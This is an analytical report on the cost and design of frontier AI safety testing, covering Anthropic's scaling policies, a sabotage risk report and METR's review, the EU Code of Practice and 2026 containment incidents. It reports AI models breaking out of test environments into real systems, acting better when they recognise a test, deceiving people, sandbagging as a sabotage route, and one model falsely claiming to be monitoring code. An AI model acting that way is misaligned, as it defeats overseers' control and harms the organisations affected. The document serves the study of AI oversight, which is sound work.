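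Anthropic had an obvious reason to blame the deadline it missed, but it also admitted to faults that support its explanation. Some of its tests lacked basic elicitation, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers. This can hide a model's abilities, so a rushed test can be worse than a late one.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025), staff first checked whether a model was "notably more capable" than the last one they had fully assessed. A model met this standard if effective compute had grown fourfold or six months of later improvements had built up. If neither applied, the policy required no further testing, although the employee in charge of the policy could still order a full assessment. Because staff compared each model with the last one they had fully assessed, not with the last release, a series of small improvements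 would eventually trigger an assessment.

In a full assessment, staff had to:

- identify the most likely ways someone could cause a catastrophe with the model
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- test it without safeguards, using tools and extra training that a realistic attacker might have
- forecast how much the results could improve before the next round

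The policy allowed about a month for all this. At that pace, assessments every three months would take up a third of the year, and assessments every six months a sixth.

If Anthropic could not show that a model was safely below a danger threshold, it had to act as if the model had crossed it and add stricter safeguards.

### What each release still requires

Version 3.0 replaced these triggers with risk reports, which Anthropic publishes every three to six months. Each report covers all publicly available models, plus internal models that add significant risk. Anthropic describes what the models can do, how they might cause a catastrophe and how well its safeguards work, and explains why the benefits justify the remaining risk. It can analyse similar models together if it justifies the grouping.

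| Version | In force from | What triggers an assessment |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | September 2023 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or three months |
| 2.0 | October 2024 | Fourfold growth in effective compute, or six months of later improvements |
| 3.0 | February 2026 | The calendar, for the risk reports; also any release significantly more capable than the models in the latest report |
| 3.3 | May 2026 | The calendar, for the risk reports; also any release significantly more capable than every model whose risks Anthropic has already analysed in public |

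Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) kept these rules in July. It also lets a report describe the company's position as of a date up to 30 days before publication, so that staff don't have to work in last-minute changes.

None of the version 3 policies requires a specific test for every release. At a public release, they require a separate risk analysis only if the model is significantly more capable than earlier ones, and staff need some measurements to decide whether it is. Anthropic publishes the risk reports in addition to the system card that comes with each major release.

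The formula for yearly testing costs therefore gains a term that does not depend on the number of releases:

*yearly cost = F + N(v·a + s·e) + R·r*

Here *R* is the number of risk reports a year and *r* is the cost of each. In the earlier example with invented units, testing eight releases cost 54 units if every release had a fresh expert campaign and 30 if only a quarter did. Adding three reports at 4 units each would raise the 30 to 42, so the reports save money only if they let the company run fewer expert campaigns. At Anthropic's recent pace of 13 launches in 50 weeks, one report would cover between three and seven new launches.

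Version 3.3 requires Anthropic to analyse individual models in fewer cases. Under version 3.0, Anthropic had to separately discuss any release that was clearly stronger than the models in its latest risk report, even if it had since analysed a still stronger model in a system card. Under version 3.3, the stronger model's system card is enough. This version took effect on 26 May 2026, two days before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, which it considered weaker than a model it had already analysed. Anthropic published an analysis of Opus 4.8 anyway.

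### When tests could no longer rule out a threshold

A model that fails a test of one part of a dangerous task probably can't do the whole task, but passing doesn't show that it can, because the rest of the task may still be too hard. These tests are cheap and useful while models fail them. Once models routinely pass, the developer can't use them to determine whether a model can do the whole task.

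Anthropic reached this point with AI research. Version 2.2 set a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher at the company. Staff could show that a model was below the threshold by showing that it could not do a wide range of programming tasks that take a person two to eight hours. Recent models have beaten the best human results on many of the automated research tests, and Anthropic no longer relies on those tests to decide whether a model has reached the threshold.

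In February 2026, Anthropic still concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 did not cross the threshold, but acknowledged that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and took more subjective judgement than it would like. When it launched Opus 4.5, it had promised to write a sabotage risk report for every later frontier model that clearly exceeded Opus 4.5's capabilities. The policy required a written case of this kind for any model that crossed the threshold. By writing one anyway, Anthropic no longer had to prove that Opus 4.6 fell short.

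Anthropic's *Sabotage Risk Report* for Opus 4.6 runs to more than 50 pages. Sabotage here means a model using its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions in a way that makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic considers eight ways this could happen, including a model doing poor safety research on purpose, hiding weaknesses in code, or corrupting the data used to train its successors. The company puts the overall risk at "very low but not negligible".

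Part of the argument rests on evidence from Opus 4.5, which people had used widely, including for important work, without seeing signs of dangerous long-term goals. Anthropic judged Opus 4.6 similar enough in training and abilities that such goals were unlikely to have appeared since. It warns that this reasoning works only if the earlier model had similar training, was not dramatically weaker and has a clean record under close observation. Even then, someone could corrupt the training data and change a model's goals without changing its abilities.

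Anthropic gave METR an unredacted copy. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the overall conclusion but finds significant problems in the reasoning. Anthropic's main evidence for the limits of what Opus 4.6 could do alone was a small survey of its employees, and METR doubts that such a survey would reliably catch a dangerous new ability. METR also thinks the model may have behaved better in some tests because it recognised them as tests. METR was uncertain whether Opus 4.6 could hide bad goals from Anthropic, which had used the model to debug its test software.

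The comparison with Opus 4.5 did not convince METR either. METR judged, from private information about the training and from its own measurements, that the two models differed too much for the older one's good behaviour to provide strong assurance. It suggested that Anthropic support the claim with experiments showing that similar changes had not altered earlier models' behaviour. METR rated this a minor issue, very unlikely to change the report's main conclusion.

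The report took expert time rather than computing power. Besides writing it, Anthropic's staff answered more than two dozen of METR's questions. This work did not delay the launch, since Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026 and published the report on 10 February, with METR's review coming later. METR says that weeks of public use without a major incident made it more confident, but this evidence was not available at launch.

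Anthropic also intended the report to cover similar models in the near future and listed the conditions under which the conclusions would still apply. METR mostly agreed but wanted to add the condition that no other major AI developer uses Claude on a large scale with weaker safeguards.

### Reusing the Mythos Preview results for Opus 4.8

In April 2026, Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos Preview, then its most capable model, with its full set of biological and chemical tests, including expert red-teaming and uplift trials. A few weeks later it released Opus 4.8, arguing in the model's system card that Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview in these areas, so the earlier conclusions still hold.

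On that basis, it skipped every biological and chemical test that needed human participants. It also did not run a new staff survey on AI research, and it estimated the model's overall ability from 11 benchmarks instead of the usual 25.

Many other tests went ahead:

- five automated tests of biological skills relevant to weapons
- four cyber tests, two of them new to Anthropic's system cards
- tests of how the model answers harmful requests and users in distress
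- a one-week bug bounty in which people tried to hijack the model with hidden instructions
- an alignment assessment with automated audits, a review of the training data and an examination of the model's internals
- outside tests by the UK AI Security Institute and Andon Labs

The card is more than 240 pages long, so reusing evidence removed the slow human studies but left most of the assessment in place.

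Comparing models also makes some saturated tests useful again. On the Virology Capabilities Test, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview both scored more than twice the human experts' average, so neither score shows that the model is safe. But the gap between their scores still suggests which model knows more virology. The comparison doesn't help when both models get full marks, as they did on one part of a longer virology task.

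| Test | Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 47.0% | 57.4% |
| First long virology task, from start to finish | 0.77 | 0.81 |
| Designing RNA sequences, best design | 10.06 | 11.22 |
| Ranking all RNA sequences by function | 0.786 | 0.768 |
| Ranking the top 5% of RNA sequences | −0.029 | 0.214 |
| Pathogens for which DNA designs evaded screening | 7 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
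| Attempts that produced a working Firefox exploit | 8.8% | 70.8% |

### Whether the comparison holds

The argument holds only if Opus 4.8 is no more capable than Mythos Preview, has safeguards at least as good for the people who can use it, and behaves about as well. The earlier verdict on Mythos Preview must also be right.

Most of the results on ability support Anthropic. Opus 4.8 did worse than Mythos Preview on seven of nine general life-science tests, tied on one and did better on one. But it also did better on two of the tests relevant to weapons, and Anthropic had to explain those results away.

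Anthropic says Mythos Preview took a reasonable approach to the screening test and the grading program wrongly marked it down. This may be true, but Anthropic had not fixed the program and was using automated tests to decide that it didn't need experts.

The other exception was the ranking of RNA sequences. A score of 1 means the predicted order matches the true one, and 0 means the two are unrelated. Opus 4.8 did slightly better across all the sequences. Anthropic added a second measure that covered only the most promising 5%, and on that Opus 4.8 did no better than chance. The new measure makes sense, because a scientist would develop only the best candidates. But it is weaker evidence than a measure chosen in advance, like the one in the 2025 laboratory trial, because Anthropic added it after seeing an awkward result.

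**Safeguards and access.** Anthropic considers the biological safeguards on Opus 4.8 at least as strong as its earlier standard. But anyone could use Opus 4.8, while Anthropic had kept Mythos Preview off general release, and a weaker model can pose a greater risk if many more people use it. Anthropic therefore separately assessed the risk that Opus 4.8 might undermine research at other AI companies or decisions in governments. It found that wider access did not significantly raise the overall risk, but admits that it can't monitor others' use of the model nearly as well as its own.

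A developer also cannot assume that safeguards work equally well on every model, and can find out only by testing them on each new one. Opus 4.8 was more vulnerable to hidden instructions than Opus 4.7 in several settings, although added protections closed the gap. On a test that asks models to reproduce known software flaws, the safeguards cut the success rate to 1.0% for Opus 4.8 and 7.1% for Opus 4.7.

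The premise about behaviour is the weakest, because a less capable model can still behave worse. On most measures of alignment, Opus 4.8 improved on Opus 4.7 and resembled Mythos Preview. But during training it reasoned more than earlier models about how its answers would be graded, and during tests it more often mentioned that it might be in a test. When researchers made the tests seem more realistic to the model, it modestly more often deceived people without prompting, helped with misuse and left out important information.

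Training can also go wrong in ways that affect only one model. In about 0.1% of Opus 4.8's training episodes, technical errors let the model's written reasoning influence its training, which can teach a model to hide its intentions. Comparing test scores would not reveal such a mistake, and Anthropic sensibly ran a full alignment assessment.

Anthropic had judged that Mythos Preview would give limited help to groups that could not already develop novel biological weapons, but it was unsure how much the model might speed up experts. That uncertainty carries over to Opus 4.8, and so would any mistake in the judgment. Similarly, one wrong classification at OpenAI can affect every model derived from the misclassified one. Anthropic has since reworded the relevant threshold, and it believes its earlier arguments satisfy the new wording too. Early results from tests still in development made it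 somewhat more confident.

For an ability such as weapons design, comparison with a tested model is enough only if the new model is no stronger. A model that may be stronger than every tested one needs its own expert campaign. A company that follows this rule pays *e* mainly for models that are more capable than all its previous ones, and it can test weaker models cheaply as long as its results for the strongest model stay current.

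Anthropic skipped tests with human participants for Opus 4.8. People did take part in testing the later Opus 5.5, in the bacteriophage exercise that was later used as a point of comparison for Mythos 5.2, but Anthropic may have collected that evidence only after the launch.

For AI research, Anthropic replaced the staff survey with examples from daily work. In a sample of about 5,600 sessions with Opus 4.8, staff flagged cases where the model fell short of a competent researcher. In one, it repeatedly claimed to be watching a set of code changes when nothing was running. It then wrote itself a rule about monitoring properly and broke it several times. Collecting these examples took little extra work because employees were already using the model. The examples show that the model could not simply replace a senior researcher, but Anthropic acknowledges that they do not show how much it speeds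 up the people who use it.

### Less predictable duties, more time for review

Outsiders could check whether Anthropic kept to the old testing intervals. Anthropic had to admit a three-day delay because its policy specified the interval in months. "Significantly more capable" has no numerical threshold, and Anthropic decides for itself when a release meets that description. Anthropic also acknowledges in version 3.0 that developers may disagree widely about what counts as a good risk assessment.

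The rewrite also weakened the link between test results and the company's decisions, which makes expensive tests less valuable. Before version 3.0, Anthropic had committed to keeping the risk from its models acceptable whatever its competitors did. It now promises to delay a model that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research only in certain cases, such as when it has a clear lead, though it says it may pause in others.

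Anthropic defends the rewrite by saying that its thresholds were far more ambiguous than it had expected. Some models clearly came close to a threshold, but no available test could settle whether they had crossed it, so Anthropic added the safeguards without waiting for proof. This approach can also reduce the testing needed. Anthropic's leading public models now have default safeguards meant to stop them from helping amateurs make known biological weapons, so the company has worked on better tests for novel weapons instead of improving the tests for known ones. It still has to run the safeguards and keep checking them for weaknesses.

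The old policy did not require new tests for every release either. Version 2.2 exempted a model from further testing if it was weaker than the last fully assessed one, so the kind of comparison used for Opus 4.8 was already allowed. Anthropic tested Opus 4.8 much more than version 2.2 would have required.

Moving the main assessment away from the launch also gives outsiders more time. When the policy requires a full external review, Anthropic asks the reviewers to comment within 30 days, which is longer than any of the documented pre-release testing periods above. So far it has promised such a review only in limited cases, mainly when a report covers a model that could transform AI research and omits information that readers need to judge the risk. But reviewers of a periodic report may find a serious fault in a model only after customers have been using it for months.

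## The EU Code of Practice: a minimum testing period and lighter duties for similar models

Anthropic decides for itself whether a new Claude model differs enough from earlier ones to need its own risk analysis, but in the European Union developers have to justify that kind of decision to a regulator. The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies whose general-purpose models carry "systemic risk", a category that roughly covers the most advanced models on the market. On 10 July 2025 the European Commission published a Code of Practice that sets out one way to meet those duties. Its safety chapter, which the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* reproduces in full, suggests how long testers should have with a model and defines when a company can rely on tests of an earlier one.

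Companies don't have to sign the Code, but signing lowers their administrative burden, according to CSET, a think tank at Georgetown University. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI were among those that signed in 2025. xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

The experts who led the drafting assumed that the chapter would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. But the Act presumes systemic risk in any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the experts warned that hundreds of models could pass that threshold within a few years. Unless the Commission adjusts it, many more models will need this testing, including some far less capable than the best.

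### What a company must do for each model

A company that has signed the Code must carry out a full risk assessment before it puts a model on the EU market. The company identifies the risks, analyses each one and decides which are acceptable. If any are not, it adds safeguards and repeats the assessment. The assessment must always cover four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of human control; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation.

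The analysis has to include tests of the model. Testers must get at least as much out of it as a realistic attacker could, and they need access to the version with the fewest safeguards. They also have to test it without a fixed script to look for unexpected abilities. The chapter suggests methods such as human uplift studies, but companies can choose others.

Independent outside evaluators must also test the model. The company can skip this step if the model is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one, or if it cannot find a qualified evaluator despite starting its search early, for instance with a public call lasting 20 business days. In the second case, it must account for the extra uncertainty when deciding whether the risk is acceptable. After release, the company must give outside evaluators free access to the model, and it normally can't delay their findings for more than 30 business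 days.

The company reports all this to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In its Model Report, the company explains why the risks are acceptable and what could change that judgement. It also includes the test results, with at least five randomly chosen samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each relevant test. The company may submit the full report up to 15 business days late if it has sent the AI Office an interim version and the office believes it is acting in good faith. This extension doesn't apply to the risk assessment itself.

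Between full assessments, the company runs lighter tests, such as automated suites, at points it has chosen in advance. It might run them after a set time, after a certain amount of training, or before giving more people access. These tests don't have to meet the chapter's standards for full evaluations, but a worrying result should lead to a broader investigation. OpenAI's two-stage procedure is similar.

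A company must update its report when it has good reason to think its case for accepting the risks no longer holds, such as a serious incident, a new tool that the model can use, or a better testing method. If the reason is a deliberate change by the company to the model, it must finish a new full assessment before releasing the change, but it can reuse any parts of the old assessment that still apply.

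The rule applies to changes in a model's tendencies as well as its abilities, so it could cover a personality update like the one that made GPT-4o flatter its users. OpenAI's own framework did not cover that update. But the Code would require a new assessment only if the flattery undermined the company's case that the systemic risks were acceptable, and most changes of tone would not.

A company must also update the reports on its most capable models every six months. The Code allows exceptions, which OpenAI later adopted in its own rules. One applies when the company will release a more capable model within a month.

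### Twenty business days

The chapter requires companies to give both internal and external testers enough time to design or adapt their tests, fix bugs, run the tests and analyse the results. It gives "at least 20 business days" as an example of a period that suits most risks and methods. The 20 days are a benchmark rather than a strict minimum, so a company could defend a shorter period for a familiar test and might need a longer one for a new method.

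AEF-1, a standard for independent testing, also uses the figure of 20 business days. The AI Evaluator Forum, a network of outside testers that Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. AEF-1 describes 20 business days as "often necessary" for "substantially novel systems", in a passage quoted by miclchen. This is narrower than the Code's claim, since many updates are not substantially novel. AEF-1 also has no legal force, so evaluators can't use it to compel a developer to give them that much time.

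Evaluators can at least tell readers when they had too little time. SecureBio, which helped write AEF-1, publishes how long it had access to a model. If that was not long enough, it also publishes how this probably affected its judgement of the risk.

Since 2024, the median top-scoring model has kept its lead for about seven weeks, so a delay of twenty business days (four weeks) would use up 57% of that time. This helps explain why companies resist long testing periods just before a launch, although they would not necessarily lose 57% of the model's income, because customers keep using a model after a competitor overtakes it.

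The actual delay is usually shorter than the testing period, because other work goes on at the same time. Once staff have a version of the model worth testing, they still need to finish its safeguards, prepare the computers that will run it, write documentation and try it with early customers. If testing takes *T* days, repairs and retesting take *R*, and the other launch work takes *L*, then:

*delay = T + R − L*, or zero if *L* is larger

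Suppose the other work takes 15 business days. If the testers find nothing serious, 20 days of testing delay the launch by 5 days. A fault that takes 10 days to fix and retest would extend the delay to 15 days. If the company let the testers start 10 days earlier, on a checkpoint close to the final model, it would cut the 15-day delay to 5, but it would then have to show that the results still applied to the version it released.

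METR's test of GPT-5 shows that such a schedule is possible. METR received its first checkpoint exactly 20 business days before the release, although it may not have had access throughout that period.

Frequent releases make testing harder to schedule. Anthropic recently had 13 launches in 50 weeks. If one team tested them in turn for four weeks each, it would need 52 weeks and have no time to build new tests. Two teams could keep up, but the company would have to pay for both.

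The chapter doesn't estimate these costs. As a rough guide, suppose that three outside specialists examine each of the four listed risks for a month, at the $25,000 a month assumed earlier for each person's salary and overheads. That comes to $300,000 per model, or $3.9 million for 13 launches. If only five of those launches needed outside testing, the total would be $1.5 million. These figures exclude the company's own staff and computing power.

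### When a model counts as similarly safe

The Code's main way of saving this effort is to let a company compare a new model with a "safe reference model". The comparison covers one risk at a time, so a model can qualify for biological weapons and fail to qualify for cyberattacks. It has to meet three conditions:

- The company doesn't foresee any materially different way in which the new model could cause the harm.
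- On light-weight benchmarks of general ability and of abilities relevant to the risk, the new model scores no higher than the reference model, within a negligible margin of error. The company may disregard minor increases that don't materially raise the risk.
- The company knows of no difference in abilities, tendencies or safeguards that could be expected to raise the risk materially, and has no other reason to think the new model more dangerous.

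The reference model normally needs to have passed a full assessment, and the AI Office must have its Model Report. The company also has to know the model well, which is assumed if the company built it. If the company later finds the reference model was not safe, it has six months to find another one or do the work it skipped.

Under the Code, models that were on the market before July 2025 can serve as reference models without a full assessment. For example, OpenAI could in principle use GPT-4.1, although the company never published a system card for it. This exemption matters less each year because it helps only with new models that are no more capable than one from early 2025.

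A similarly safe model still needs a good deal of work:

| Duty | Most models | Similarly safe models |
|---|---|---|
| Full risk assessment by the company | Required | Required |
| Model Report for the AI Office | Required | Required, with a justification of the comparison |
| Outside testing before release | Required for each risk | Not required for risks on which the model qualifies |
| Free access for outside evaluators after release | Required | Not required for risks on which the model qualifies |
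| Updated report every six months | Required for the company's most capable models | Not required if the model qualifies on every risk |
| Public summary of the report | Required where it helps to assess or reduce risk | Not required |

The rule therefore mainly reduces outside scrutiny. This saves expert time, but people outside the company and the AI Office may never see the comparison the exemption is based on.

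Anthropic used the same reasoning when it argued that Claude Opus 4.8 was no more capable than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.8 scored higher on two weapons-related tests, and under the Code Anthropic would have had to explain those results, as it did in the model's system card.

### A flagship and two smaller models

Suppose a company has fully assessed a flagship model and wants to release two smaller ones a month later. It has trained one of these, the mid-size model, further on programming. All the scores in this example are invented.

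| Test | Flagship | Mid-size | Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| General ability | 80 | 74 | 60 |
| Biological weapons | 55 | 50 | 31 |
| Cyberattacks | 62 | 68 | 35 |
| Loss of control | 40 | 38 | 20 |
| Manipulation | 58 | 55 | 44 |
| Jailbreak attempts that succeed | 2% | 2% | 9% |

The mid-size model can qualify for lighter duties on three of the four risks. Its extra training made it better than the flagship at cyberattacks, so outsiders have to test it for that risk.

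The small model scores lower than the flagship on every test of ability, but its safeguards fail more often, and the company has to judge whether that matters. If the model knows too little biology to help with a weapon even when it answers freely, weaker safeguards may not raise that risk. Manipulation is harder to judge, because the small model is nearly as good at it as the flagship and would be easier to misuse. The company could improve the safeguards and test them again, or pay for outside testing of the manipulation risk.

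In the invented units used earlier, an expert campaign costs 4, so three would cost 12. If each campaign's cost divides equally among the four risks, and the company repairs the small model's safeguards, expert testing costs 4 for the flagship, 1 for the mid-size model and nothing for the small one, or 5 in total. The company still pays 0.5 per model for automated tests, plus the cost of the repair.

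The company learned about the weak safeguards only because it tested them. The third condition covers *known* differences, and the benchmarks in the second condition measure ability, so a company that never tried to jailbreak the small model might believe it qualified. The full assessment closes most of this gap because it includes testing the safeguards under attack wherever the company relies on them to keep a risk acceptable.

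If the company launches the flagship with only an interim report, the AI Office won't yet have the full Model Report required for a reference model. The company would probably have to send that report before using the flagship to justify lighter duties for the smaller models.

### Small differences in a chain of comparisons

Now suppose the company replaces its flagship five times. Each new model scores 2 points higher on the biology test than the one before, which the company treats as a minor increase. The increases add up, as small updates do under OpenAI's framework, and the score rises from 55 to 65. If each model serves as the reference for the next, outsiders may never test any of the five for biological risks.

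It is unclear whether the Code allows a similarly safe model to become a reference model itself. A reference model must have completed the full assessment, and a similarly safe model also goes through one, which suggests that it could qualify. But the chapter elsewhere mentions parts of the assessment that a company has "exempted and/or reduced" for a similarly safe model. On a strict reading, a model with a reduced assessment has not completed the full assessment and can't be a reference model.

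The chapter has some protection against a long chain. A company can't disregard an increase that materially raises the risk, and it must have no other reason to think the new model more dangerous. By the fifth model, staff who looked back at the original would have such a reason, but the comparison itself doesn't require them to look back. Requiring companies to compare each new model with the last one that outsiders tested would solve the problem. Anthropic's earlier policy had a similar rule.

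Random error makes small differences between models hard to detect. If two models each answer about half of 100 questions correctly, the difference between their scores has a margin of error of about 14 percentage points. Reducing that margin to 2 points would take about 4,800 questions, assuming the errors in the two scores are independent. Giving both models the same questions and comparing their answers one by one can reduce the number needed, but a short benchmark still can't establish that two models are equally capable.

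The Code requires a wide safety margin when measurements are uncertain. A company with a 100-question test might decide that a new model qualifies only if it scores at least 14 points below the reference model. The small model in the example would qualify on biology, where it is 24 points behind, but the mid-size model would not. Applied strictly, the rule saves much more money on clearly weaker models than on those nearly as capable as the flagship.

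### Who counts as an independent evaluator

To meet the outside-testing requirement, a company must use independent evaluators, which the chapter defines as those with no financial, operational or management dependence on the company. SecureBio asks some companies to cover the cost of a test but never accepts payment that depends on the result. Whether such a fee creates financial dependence is partly determined by how much the evaluator relies on it.

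AEF-1 has its own rules on conflicts of interest. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, Bak-Coleman (2026), a critic of the forum, objects that the standard's employment check misses evaluators who recently worked for a developer or have a job offer from one. He also argues that the standard can't stop a company from influencing evaluators by controlling their future access, the same pressure that former METR researcher Lawrence Chan described. The forum could fix the first problem fairly easily by requiring evaluators to disclose past jobs and pending offers, but the second will remain as long as companies choose who tests their models.

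The Commission gained the power to enforce the Act's rules on these models in August 2026. On 21 October it published a workshop report, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, on how it might score evaluators for qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations had discussed the AI Office's proposal in July and asked for clearer criteria for financial and management independence, among other things. The report includes the AI Office's responses, which the Office describes as current views that may change.

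Stricter scoring would make outside tests more trustworthy but could leave fewer people to do them. Suppose each of the 5 to 15 companies the drafters expected releases five models a year that need outside testing. At four weeks per model, each risk would take 100 to 300 weeks of work, enough to keep two to six teams busy all year. If each of the four risks needs its own specialists, the total is 8 to 24 teams. The 19 organisations at the workshop would fall short of the upper figure even if each supplied one full-time team, and some may not meet the final criteria.

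The AI Office also needs specialists to read the reports and judge the comparisons. When the Code came out, its drafters asked the Commission to expand the AI safety unit to 100 people. They also criticised its slow hiring and contrasted it with the UK AI Security Institute, which recruits leading researchers directly and pays them far more than other government employees.

Companies can reduce their fixed costs by sharing documents and methods. METR (2025) has released a sample safety framework, including a section on similarly safe models, into the public domain, so any company can copy and adapt it. The Code also encourages companies to share tests and the systems that run them. Companies still need to test each new model, but sharing spreads the cost of preparing for those tests.

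### Annual audits in Illinois and standards for evaluators in California

The Illinois law SB 315 requires annual audits of developers from 2028. In the formula for yearly testing costs, these audits add to *R·r*, the term for periodic reports. A company pays for one audit a year whether it releases two models or thirteen, although an auditor with more models to consider will probably charge more. Under the Code, companies must also review their overall safety framework at least every 12 months, but most of the Code's costs recur with each model.

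An annual audit can't replace testing before release. If a company launches a dangerous model the week after an audit, the next audit may be almost a year away. At the recent median of seven weeks between changes of lead, the lead would change hands about seven times before then. An audit is better suited to questions that don't change with every release, such as whether a company follows its own testing rules or gives evaluators enough time.

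California has started with the evaluators. In September 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, on standards for verification organisations, and AB 1405, on the register. The cost of these measures depends on the number of evaluators, not the number of models a company releases. Newsom also asked a group of experts to advise him by November 2026 on standards for an adequate audit and on whether to require evaluators inside the most advanced companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio. Requiring evaluators inside companies would cost developers much more than a register does.

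People disagree about what compulsory testing achieves. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, said that organisations tend to do the minimum when they run an assessment only because the law requires it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan worries more about voluntary tests that companies run to reassure the public, and thinks strong legal requirements can prevent them.

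O'Shaughnessy's objection applies to the Code. A company can give testers exactly 20 business days but a poor version of the model, or choose benchmarks on which its new model scores no higher than the old one. The AI Office can ask the company for more samples of a test's inputs and outputs, and ask why it chose its method. But the Office will find such problems only if it has enough skilled staff to look for them.

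## The test incidents of 2026: paying for containment and for tests during training

To test a model's hacking skills, testers have to let it attack something, and they usually switch off some of its safeguards. They therefore depend on containment, the barriers and monitoring that keep a model inside its test. In the summer of 2026, containment failed at several companies.

OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that its models had escaped from an isolated test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face. Anthropic then searched its own records, and its *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how three Claude models got into the real systems of three organisations. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and the testing firm Irregular had left the test machines connected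 to the internet, so the models had not broken out of a sealed environment. On 4 August, the UK AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access.

### Investigations, pauses and repairs

Anthropic stopped all its cyber evaluations on 23 July and began reviewing 141,006 past runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. The three incidents consisted of six of those runs, or about one in 23,500. Reading every transcript at five minutes each would have taken one person almost six working years. Anthropic identified all three incidents by 24 July, so software must have done most of the searching.

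The earliest incident had gone unnoticed for about three months. US Rep. Casar's office argues in a letter that nothing in Anthropic's account suggests the company's own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) says the company had generally reviewed only a sample of its evaluation transcripts after the fact. A random 10% sample would have had only a 47% chance of including any of the six runs.

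By 31 August, Anthropic had let outside testers resume cyber evaluations under new rules. The halt in these evaluations came in the weeks before the company launched Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 on 1 September, so outsiders may have had little time to test those models' hacking skills. Anthropic also paused, for several weeks, its riskier reinforcement learning environments, which are the tasks and software used in that training.

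Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work as part of a security effort it began in April because it thought its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. The reassignment was not a response to the incidents. At the $25,000 a month assumed earlier for each engineer's salary and overheads, their time would cost about $3.75 million a month. The company also paused most new product features during the effort.

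OpenAI has not published the cost of its investigation. Outside experts estimate that the computing alone cost $4 million to $15 million, or two to eight times the price of the 2025 laboratory trial (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*).

Immediately after the attack, OpenAI stopped running its most capable models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. Staff then examined each workload before letting it restart. The company later paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. OpenAI says it restarted its largest run on 28 August but still held back some smaller experiments.

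Part of this delay had another cause. On 7 August, OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. The company's Preparedness Framework required it to slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). OpenAI would therefore have paid for some of the new security even if no model had escaped. Smaller training runs and work on products continued during the pause.

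Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, said that the isolation controls had not been configured and that the firm fixed this the same day, according to EconoTimes' *Irregular CEO Says Setup Error Gave AI Tests Internet Access* (2026). Checking everything else took more work, and Irregular has since described improving its setup documents, sharing forensic evidence with customers and revalidating its test environments, according to a commentary in SC Media. It also has to check the details of its scenarios. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* explains that staff had given a fictional company a name that turned out to match a real website.

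Constantin (2026) reports in *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* that Irregular traced breaches disclosed by Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta to this one issue. Developers save money by using the same supplier's tests, but a mistake by that supplier can then affect all of them.

### Which costs recur

Much of the companies' spending in July and August was for repairs they shouldn't have to repeat, but most of those repairs also created work that recurs with new tests, models or training runs.

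| Area | Paid once | Paid repeatedly |
|---|---|---|
| Log review | Searching past runs | Reviewing the transcripts of new evaluations |
| Isolation | Rebuilding sandboxes and cutting research clusters off from the internet | Checking the setup before every evaluation and attacking the sandbox with new models |
| Monitoring | Building software that detects and stops dangerous actions | Running it, and having staff answer its alerts |
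| Training environments | Overhauling the system that supplies them | Checking new and repaired environments before training |
| Test suites | Writing tests based on the incidents | Running them on every later model |

On 20 September, a model that OpenAI was training gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*. The company has since built a "Control Room" that can halt research workloads within 35 seconds of an order to stop. This should limit the damage from another escape but won't prevent one, and another incident could force another pause.

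Isolation needs repeated testing because barriers that contained one model may not contain a stronger one. Anthropic now asks outside partners to have the model under test look for weaknesses in the sandbox before the evaluation begins. People have to supervise this search closely, ideally with the sandbox inside a second one. Partners also have to confirm that every challenge can be solved, because an agent that cannot complete its task often looks for another way and may leave the permitted area.

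These checks use up scarce testing time. The UK institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6, so one day of checks would have taken a third of that time. The institute could prepare its equipment in advance, but it couldn't have the model examine the sandbox until it had access.

Monitoring costs depend on how much computing the company monitors. OpenAI estimates the overhead at roughly 20% of the computing used to run the monitored models, though this varies widely between workloads. For an agent test like AutoformBench, which cost about $14,000 per model, monitoring would add about $2,800. Reinforcement learning uses far more computing because the model makes a huge number of attempts. If a developer spent half of a $50 million training budget on monitored attempts, monitoring would add about $5 million.

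OpenAI has not said what share of its computing it monitors, so outsiders cannot calculate the total cost. A spokesperson said customers would not pay for the monitoring, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

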